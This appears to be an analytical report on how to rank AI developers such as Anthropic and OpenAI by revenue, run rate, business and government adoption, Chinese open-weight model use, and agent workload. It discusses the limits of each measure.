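The July figure came from a press report, but it is also credible. Anthropic's run rate grew from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or about 7.6% a month. At that pace, it would have been about $67 billion in mid-August, the middle of the quarter. Leaks of quarterly revenue were also accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which estimated the company's finances from public reports before the filing came out, gives first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, compared with $4.731 billion in the filing.

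The close match in May is partly luck. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 35% a month between the first and second quarters, so a 28-day window two weeks earlier might have given a run rate of only $40 billion. When revenue is growing that fast, a run rate is of little use without its date.

Auditors checked the filing's figures for 2025, but Rijo notes that the accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, which makes them weaker evidence.

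OpenAI's annualized revenue for September is roughly consistent with its quarterly revenue. Third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is growth of about 14% a month, so September's annualized revenue should have been around $46 billion. OpenAI told investors that it was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Sales may have grown faster that month because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, or the company's projection of usage may have been optimistic.

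Recognised revenue can keep rising from one quarter to the next after the run rate stops growing. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September. If it stayed there through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

### Gross and net booking

Customers can buy Claude and OpenAI's models from the developers or through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A developer that sells through a cloud company can book the sale gross, recording the full price the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, or net, recording only the part it receives. Under accounting rules, the choice depends largely on who controls the service before the customer receives it.

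Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $36. Anthropic's revenue is $100 if it books the sale gross and $64 if it books it net, but its profit is the same. Anthropic books these sales gross and, as Epoch AI explains, also pays for the chips that serve them. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips when it sold OpenAI's models, and OpenAI booked only the 20% of sales that Microsoft passed on. A $100 sale through Microsoft therefore added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, compared with $100 for Anthropic on a cloud sale of the same size.

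Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025, about 8% of its revenue. Epoch AI uses this payment to estimate the companies' sales of Claude. The companies reportedly took about half of the gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct costs of providing the service. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, they took between 20% and 40% of the price, and their sales of Claude were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate is roughly $1 billion.

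| Anthropic's 2025 revenue, by method | If clouds sold $1 billion of Claude | If clouds sold $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| After subtracting the payment to clouds | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Keeping only 20% of cloud sales | $3.8 billion | $3.1 billion |

None of these methods changes the ranking for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked accounts that show OpenAI's revenue that year as $13.07 billion.

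How cloud sales are booked matters more in 2026 because the two companies are closer in size and OpenAI's terms have changed. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by running OpenAI's models. Restating Anthropic's revenue on the same basis would therefore remove cloud sales entirely. If cloud sales still made up about 22% of Anthropic's revenue, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would fall to $13.3 billion. Subtracting only the payments to cloud providers, at the 2025 rate of 8% of total revenue, would leave $15.6 billion.

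Both results are well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The 2025 proportions may be out of date, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But cloud sales would have to make up about 41% of Anthropic's total for excluding them to bring it down to OpenAI's level.

### The $20 billion gap in OpenAI's run rate

Another way to make the comparison is to add cloud sales to OpenAI's revenue. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Just over a week later, OpenAI gave investors the figure of almost $50 billion.

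Epoch AI replaced the $70 billion figure in its database with the lower one. It explains in a note that the higher figure came from an analysis by investors, who had tried to include cloud partners' sales of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI received none of that money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, also traces the gap between the figures to investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, instead says that OpenAI itself gave investors the $70 billion figure.

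If the investors' estimate was about right, their figure is the better one to compare with Anthropic's, which includes cloud sales. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was probably about $75 billion, judging from its July and October figures. Anthropic would then lead by about 7%, compared with about 50% using the revenue that OpenAI receives. An estimate of another company's cloud sales could easily be wrong by several billion dollars, so a 7% lead is too small to show which developer's models customers spent more on.

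The higher figure is a better measure of adoption, while the lower one is a better measure of OpenAI's resources, because the company can't buy chips with money that stays at Microsoft.

### The forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

In early 2026 Epoch AI used its run-rate series to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It fitted an exponential trend to each company's figures, starting when that company first reported a run rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The projected trends met in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027, at a run rate of about $43 billion.

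That interval covered only the noise in the data, not the possibility that growth itself would change. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic had already slowed to a sevenfold rate in July 2025. If so, the trends would meet in December 2026. The companies reportedly expected even slower growth, with OpenAI budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most. If *O* and *A* are the two run rates at the start, and *g* is each company's yearly growth factor, the number of years until they meet is

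*t* = ln(*O*/*A*) / ln(*g*ₐ/*g*ₒ)

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion and Anthropic's $9 billion. If OpenAI's grew 2.2-fold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, the two run rates would be equal around May 2027.

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI around the end of March 2026. You and Bye report that Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, which would put it above $27 billion, and that the two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion. The change also appears in quarterly revenue. In the table, OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from its reported growth rates.

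| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $5.8 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The forecast had the right order and its interval included the right date, but its central estimate was about four months late. The companies' own budgets were off by more than a year. Anthropic grew much faster than its trend that spring, while OpenAI's revenue rose only 17% from the first quarter to the second. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough to set off a burst of growth around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The product figures fit that explanation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion by February, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

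Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, and in November it looked as if it might be catching up.

Reports in December reversed that impression. According to Forlini, OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. That implies a target of about $62 billion. In October, Dina had reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would require 40% growth in December. The latest run rate Anthropic has reported is $81 billion, for 31 October, about 1.6 times OpenAI's.

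### What customers' payments add to benchmark scores

Revenue reflects tasks that customers chose and paid for, rather than tasks a tester chose for a benchmark. Customers spend almost $10 billion a month on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models together, according to You and Bye. Repeat purchases are better evidence that the work was worth the price, because a first purchase may only show curiosity. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier, including those who left, now spend about nine times as much in total.

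Revenue can also diverge from benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, yet insiders partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 for the company's flat sales. Some early testers disliked using it, and one preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding. But the model can't explain the whole plateau, because sales were already flat in October, before OpenAI released it in mid-November.

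Price changes weaken the link between revenue and work. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic earned less for the same work than it would have at the old prices.

### Use that brings in little or no revenue

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. According to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 8.5% pay. OpenAI earns money from the other 1.1 billion or so by selling advertising, which had reached a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, or less than a dollar per nonpaying user per year.

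Free users have little effect on OpenAI's revenue but could matter a lot to its power. A change that made ChatGPT recommend a different medicine or describe a politician less favourably would affect free users as much as paying ones. Businesses account for a far larger share of revenue than of users. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter while its consumer revenue grew by 20%, and each now provides about half of the total.

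AI revenue is hard to isolate at Google and Meta because they put AI into products that already made money. When Gemini answers a question in Google Search, any income from that search usually appears as advertising revenue. Google would have earned some of that income without Gemini, and its accounts don't show how much Gemini added. If AI keeps people on Instagram for longer, Meta sells more advertisements but doesn't report the extra income as AI revenue. Epoch AI's revenue data therefore focuses on companies whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A ranking based on that data would leave out Google and Meta, two of the five developers with the most computing power.

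Revenue understates the influence of Chinese developers because their models are cheap and companies can download many of them for free. You and Bye report that every dedicated model developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese labs, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Even the largest Chinese lab's run rate was therefore less than a fiftieth of OpenAI's current one. But that comparison leaves out every company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. On routing services, open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens.

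Revenue can overstate demand when a developer sells below cost. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding agent that uses $60 of computing power. The developer books $20 of revenue and loses $40. At that price, it could attract many more customers and increase its revenue quickly, but only while investors covered the losses. Some of those customers would leave if the price rose to $60.

### Computing cost per dollar of revenue

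According to its filing, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure, its largest expense, for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Tully reports the inverse, revenue per dollar of computing cost, which rose to $2.08.

| Quarter | Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $2.51 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $1.45 |
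| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 |

How much a developer spends on computing per dollar of revenue determines how much it depends on investors. A company with $10 billion in revenue that spends 48 cents per dollar has $5.2 billion left for staff, marketing and everything else. A company with the same revenue that spends $2.51 per dollar has to raise $15.1 billion to cover computing alone. The two would rank equally on revenue, but only the first could pay for its computing without investors.

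The ratio fell mainly because revenue grew faster than computing costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost fifteen times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs were four times as high. The ratio rose in the third quarter, when the company bought expensive capacity at short notice. Gross booking also lowers the ratio slightly. If Anthropic subtracted the clouds' share from its revenue, and that share was still 8%, the second-quarter figure would be about 52 cents.

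A developer can have a ratio above one without selling below cost, because computing costs include research and training. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The average sale therefore easily covered the computing power it required.

OpenAI is further from breaking even than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out certain expenses, was about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Landymore gives a loss of $13.5 billion, apparently before those adjustments, which would make it $2.35. Because these figures cover all operating costs, they should be compared with Anthropic's total operating expenses of $17.5 billion,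 or $1.03 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's total even includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

OpenAI could afford such losses for almost three years at the rate it expects to spend cash in 2026. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Fortune, and reportedly expects to use $45 billion of cash that year. Much of the spending also pays for research that could produce a better model and more revenue later. A developer could improve its margin immediately by halving its research spending, but it would risk having a weaker model to sell the following year.

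## Use by companies and governments: surveys, payment records and public contracts

Revenue totals do not show how many customers a developer has or who they are. A developer with $10 billion in sales could have ten thousand business customers or only ten. It would reach much more of the economy with ten thousand, while losing one of only ten could cost it $1 billion in sales. Outsiders learn about business customers from payment records, surveys, and developers' own counts, and about government customers from contracts, agencies' published lists of AI uses, and bulk purchasing deals.

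### Payment records

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes monthly figures on business adoption of each developer's AI products. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp's software reads the merchant names and individual items on their receipts and bills. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product, whether it spends $20 on one subscription or $20 million.

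*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Ramp also publishes each developer's share of spending on tokens, but only from businesses that use its software for tracking AI bills. Ramp warns that these shares are not representative of all its customers' AI spending.

| Developer | Share of firms paying it, October 2026 | Share of token spending, week ending 23 October |
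|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.8% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| SpaceXAI | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.3% (September) | – |
| Google | – | 1.9% |

The shares of firms overlap because many firms pay more than one developer. In total, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some kind of AI, so the share that paid both Anthropic and OpenAI was at least

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

That is half of all the firms that pay for AI. Kharazian's earlier post, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. He suggested that teams within a company might prefer different models, or that companies were trying a second supplier and would eventually choose one. The overlap has kept growing, so most companies haven't made that choice yet.

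Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business adoption in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). OpenAI's share had barely grown over the previous year (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, 2026), but within a few months it reached 39.5% (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026). Some of that increase may reflect changes in Ramp's sample, which has grown a lot since the index launched with just over 30,000 businesses (Ramp, 2025).

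Ramp acknowledges that its customers may be more likely than other firms to adopt AI. In September, 79.9% of its customers in the information sector paid for AI, compared with 33.0% in hotels and restaurants, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of industries. The index also excludes free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work. Both omissions probably lower OpenAI's figure the most, since about nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing.

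Purchases through cloud companies are another likely gap. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the merchant on the bill is Amazon, and Ramp does not say whether it credits such purchases to Anthropic. Google is probably undercounted the most, because many companies buy Gemini as part of Google's cloud or office software, and their bills may not list it separately. Ramp's adoption table does not list Google, and Google has only 1.9% of token spending on Ramp, though it had 21% of spending on Vercel's routing service in April.

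### Share of firms and share of spending

A developer can lead by number of firms and receive only a small share of the money. Kharazian found that the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Suppose 99 firms with 50 employees each spend $16.32 per employee on one developer's models, and one firm of the same size spends $10,200 per employee on a rival's. The first developer would have 99 of the 100 firms but receive about 14% of the spending.

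| Invented example | Developer with many small accounts | Developer with one large account |
|---|---|---|
| Paying firms | 99 | 1 |
| Monthly spending | $80,784 | $510,000 |
| Share of spending | 14% | 86% |

The real market is nearly this lopsided. By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Within companies, engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share has grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. A ranking by spending therefore mostly reflects which models a fairly small number of software teams prefer.

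The share of firms is better evidence of how widely a developer's decisions would be felt. If the developer with 99 customers changed how its model answers legal questions, staff at 99 firms would get different advice. The share of spending is better evidence of how much work the models do. The firm that spends $510,000 a month would probably have the most trouble replacing its supplier.

Anthropic ranked first on both measures in October 2026, but its lead in spending is less certain than it appears in the table. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Total token spending rose by 8.9%, so spending on Anthropic must have grown by about 28% and spending on OpenAI fallen by about 14%. But Kharazian reports that over all of October, token spending grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and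 0.5% for Anthropic. Much of the apparent swing was therefore probably noise from comparing two single weeks.

### Surveys of businesses

Surveys can include firms that use AI without paying for it. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a venture capital investor's comparison of adoption measures, reports that 19.8% said they had in the period ending 3 May 2026.

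Ramp's figure for the share of firms that pay for AI had already reached 46.6% by January. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) attributes the gap between its figure and the bureau's to the wording of the bureau's survey. For two and a half years, the bureau asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and its estimates stayed between 3% and 9%. A restaurant owner who used ChatGPT to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The bureau broadened the question in November 2025.

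The new wording narrowed the gap, but 19.8% is still less than half of Ramp's figure. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Census survey represents businesses across the country, including small local firms that have no need for corporate spending software. The two figures also cover different periods. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for a subscription, even if nobody uses it, while the same firm should answer no to the Census Bureau.

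Ramp's 44.8% for Anthropic is therefore a poor estimate of the share of American businesses that use Claude. Among Ramp's customers, 79% of the firms that pay for AI pay Anthropic. If the same share of the AI users in the Census survey did so, the national figure would be about 16%. The true figure is probably lower, because small firms that are new to AI seem more likely to start with a free chatbot.

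The consulting firm McKinsey reports much higher use. In its survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Large organisations qualify easily because use in one department is enough, and Benaich reports that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Benaich argues that these percentages can differ without any of them being wrong, because they describe different groups of businesses.

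The Census and McKinsey figures can't be used to rank developers because both cover AI in general. Some investors' surveys ask buyers which developers they use, but the investor may own part of a company in the ranking. For example, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first among business customers in 2025. Ramp's payment records later showed the same order, which suggests that the result was not due only to Menlo's stake. Still, a shareholder's survey is weaker evidence than payment records from a company with less to gain from the result.

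### Developers' counts of large customers

Developers know their direct customers better than any surveyor does, but they choose which counts to publish. Tully reports that Anthropic's October filing listed 11,900 businesses that each bring the company more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. That is 12.5 times as many, close to the twelvefold growth in the company's quarterly revenue over a year.

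The count gives little information about the largest customers, because one that spends $500 million counts the same as one that spends $100,000. If all 11,900 customers spent exactly $100,000 a year, they would bring in $1.19 billion, less than 2% of Anthropic's latest run rate. The count can also rise without any new customers, such as when an existing customer increases its spending from $90,000 to $110,000. If Anthropic raised its prices by a fifth, some customers would cross the $100,000 threshold without using Claude more.

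Google's closest published count is the number of business customers that used more than 100 billion tokens in a year. Comparing it with Anthropic's count requires knowing what those customers paid per token.

| | Ramp AI Index | Census Bureau survey | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | US firms that use Ramp | A representative US sample | Anthropic's own customers |
| What it counts | Firms that paid during a month | Firms that used AI within two weeks | Firms that bring in over $100,000 a year |
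| Names the developer | Yes | No | Anthropic only |
| Use bought through a cloud company | May be missing | Included | Unclear |

None of the three counts seats, meaning employees with a licence or account. Okta (2026), whose software manages employees' logins, comes a little closer by counting the business accounts for each AI application. But one application can run on several developers' models. For example, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant in Okta's data, lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

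### Chinese models that payment records miss

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb would therefore add nothing to Alibaba's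 share of customers in a payment dataset like Ramp's, however much it used Qwen.

DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation. The company therefore spent at least $125,000 on running them, but the money went to whoever supplied the computing power. (DoorDash may also have used its own machines.)

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Payment records would attribute the model's use to Anysphere rather than Moonshot, because customers pay Anysphere and Ramp's figures list Cursor as a separate supplier. The public learned of Moonshot's part only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

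The committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. A few months earlier, however, Ramp had called adoption "still very low". Its best proxy for adoption was payments to model-serving platforms, which host many developers' models for a fee. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January.

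Ramp calls the proxy imperfect. It could overstate use of Chinese models because it includes firms that use the platforms only for American models, or understate it because it leaves out firms that run Chinese models on their own machines or on ordinary rented servers. The committees presented the three companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is. The two Republican chairmen were also arguing for policy changes, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, which gave them a reason to stress how far the models had spread.

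Downloads are the committees' main evidence of wider use. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, gives the same share for Hugging Face. The figure covers users around the world, not only American companies, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the model.

Ramp's data suggest that companies mostly use these models alongside American ones. Of the businesses that paid model-serving platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI. They look more like heavy users trying cheaper models for some tasks than companies leaving OpenAI and Anthropic.

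Some of this use may later appear in payment records. The committees found that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If those agreements include fees, a Chinese developer's share of paying customers could rise even if no company used its models more than before.

### What US government records show

USAspending.gov, the US government's public database of its spending, lists most federal contracts. It shows which agency bought from which supplier, how much the agency has committed so far and the most the contract could be worth. Headlines often use the maximum, although agencies may commit much less.

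In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes. Google, OpenAI and xAI also signed contracts that summer, and each of the four contracts had a ceiling of $200 million. A ranking by contract value would therefore show all four developers as equal, even if the Pentagon had paid one of them $150 million and another $2 million. Searching the database for a developer's name also misses purchases through cloud companies and other resellers, because the record names the reseller that holds the contract.

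Agencies' AI inventories come closer to showing use. Most civilian agencies must publish a list of the ways they use AI, with a short description of each. An entry might show that an agency uses a chatbot to draft letters, which its contract records might not. However, many entries don't name the developer, and one entry may cover five employees or fifty thousand. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, so the public lists omit the uses that matter most to national security.

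Bulk purchasing deals set a common price for many agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, negotiates them under its OneGov programme. Agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The replacement deal gives them 40% off token-based use and requires no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

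A change like this can greatly alter a contract's value even if use stays the same. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees on Claude at $1 each, so the record shows $10,000. If each employee already uses $50 worth of tokens a month at list prices, the new terms would cost the agency $30 per employee per month, or $3.6 million a year. Federal spending on Claude would appear to have grown 360-fold.

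The table lists the main federal agreements that the four developers have announced since 2025. The end date for Google comes from *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026).

| Developer | Civilian agencies (OneGov) | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% discount from October 2026 | Contract worth up to $200 million; now designated a supply-chain risk |
| Google | Discounted Gemini, due to expire at the end of September 2026 | Contract worth up to $200 million |
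| OpenAI | Deal signed in August 2025 | Contract worth up to $200 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Deal signed in September 2025 | Contract worth up to $200 million |

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government bodies use Claude, and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. That growth is hard to interpret without knowing how much agencies used Claude at the start, and the $1 price must have encouraged it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, that would mean agencies paying $1.5 billion for use worth $2.5 billion at list prices. Even if they spent all $1.5 billion in one year, it would be less than 2% of Anthropic's current run rate.

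### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Civilian agencies' use of Claude grew while Anthropic was losing its place in the military. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws in March 2026. President Trump banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

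Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got different results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown, this ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

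The rest of the government was friendlier to Anthropic than the Pentagon was. In early September, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, just after the Commerce Secretary had indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune", according to Alder (2026) in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. Days later, Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5.1 on its government platform, Alder (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. By the end of October, Anthropic had its new discount deal with civilian agencies but remained shut out of military work.

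Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so nearly all of the claimed loss must have come from other customers, such as military contractors. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure while it was suing the government. Still, a government's decision about a developer can affect far more business than the government's own contracts with it.

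A developer that can refuse certain uses of its model has more power over its customers, but the case also shows that some customers will leave rather than accept this. The judges in the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

### China's military

Chinese procurement records name AI models more directly than many American records do. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility that required the winning bidder to integrate DeepSeek. For another project, the military wanted to install models from four Chinese companies on a network with no internet connection, according to Prokerala.

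A tender shows what a buyer wants, but the finished system may never work or may get little use. Contract value would be even less informative here because DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the army's money could all go to the company that builds the facility. Once the models are running on an isolated network, their developers can't see how soldiers use them, change how they behave or switch them off. The tenders are therefore better evidence of the models' spread than of DeepSeek's power over the Chinese military.

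### Access, regular use and reliance

An organisation has access to a model if its staff can use it, for example because it has bought licences. It uses the model regularly if the model is part of its ordinary work. It relies on the model if losing it would stop or seriously disrupt that work until the organisation found a replacement. A law firm may have licences for 200 lawyers, 30 of whom use the model every week, and still lose only some convenience if the developer cuts it off.

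| Source | Access | Regular use | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's share of firms | Yes, if paid | No | No |
| Ramp's token data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Census Bureau survey | Yes | Partly: use within two weeks | No |
| Okta's account counts | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's large customers | Yes | Probably, since most pay by use | No |
| Federal contracts | Yes | Only where payment depends on use | No |
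| Agency AI inventories | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| House investigation | Yes | Yes, for Airbnb | Partly, for DoorDash |

Large user counts often show little more than that people have access. Nextgov reported in a July headline that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users. That number alone doesn't distinguish someone who logged in once from someone who uses the platform every day.

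Token records are better evidence of regular use, because unused subscriptions consume no tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is stable from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, like their card spending. This suggests that people use the models as part of their working week.

Reliance is the hardest to measure because it depends on how quickly a customer could switch. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A count of the 25 model families would not show this difference.

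Spending is also a poor guide to reliance. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. Many of them can leave at short notice. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts make leaving more expensive, but do not make the customer's work harder to move. A company that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic may also find it easier to manage without one of them.

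Customers can also rely on a model without relying on its developer. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions of Qwen, Airbnb's assistant could keep answering guests with the copy Airbnb already has. The same assistant built on Claude would stop working the day Anthropic cut off the company running it, unless that company had another model ready.

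## Work done by AI agents: usage logs, public code and capacity estimates

How much a company relies on a model can differ from how much work the model does for it. For example, a company may be able to easily replace a model it uses heavily. The closest measure of what a developer does in the world would be a count of the tasks its agents complete, because each completed task is work that somebody wanted. No such count exists, so outsiders use samples from developers' logs, public code written by agents, and estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run.

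### No agreed unit of work

Agent work is hard to measure mainly because there is no agreed definition of a task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a login page to a website. The agent works for 20 minutes, the programmer asks for a change, and the agent works for another 10 minutes before submitting the code for review. The table shows this job measured in six units that developers and researchers use.

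| Unit | Count for the same job |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test | 60 |
| Turns, or stretches of work between human messages | 2 |
| Sessions | 1 |
| Agent-workdays, or eight hours of running time | 0.06 |
| Pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code | 1 |
| Hours a person would have needed | 4 |

Researchers choose the unit that suits their question. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses turns to study how long agents work alone, but groups them into sessions to study productivity. Counting is harder when agents start other agents. If the agent in the example had handed the page's design, code and tests to three subagents, the number of agents would rise from one to four, but the programmer would still get one login page.

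Tasks also vary greatly in length. An agent can rename a file in seconds, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents completing research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A count that weighted both equally would mostly measure how many small jobs people delegate.

### What developers' logs show

Anthropic has published several studies based on samples of its own logs. For the fourth report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, it analysed one million chatbot conversations and one million API transcripts from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that this was the company's first systematic look at how often Claude succeeds. Success rates fell as tasks became more complex, and Anthropic cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half. Because Anthropic chose the sample size, the sample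 can show what share of tasks succeeds but not how many tasks Claude completed that month. The data also predate the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and the growth in agent use that followed.

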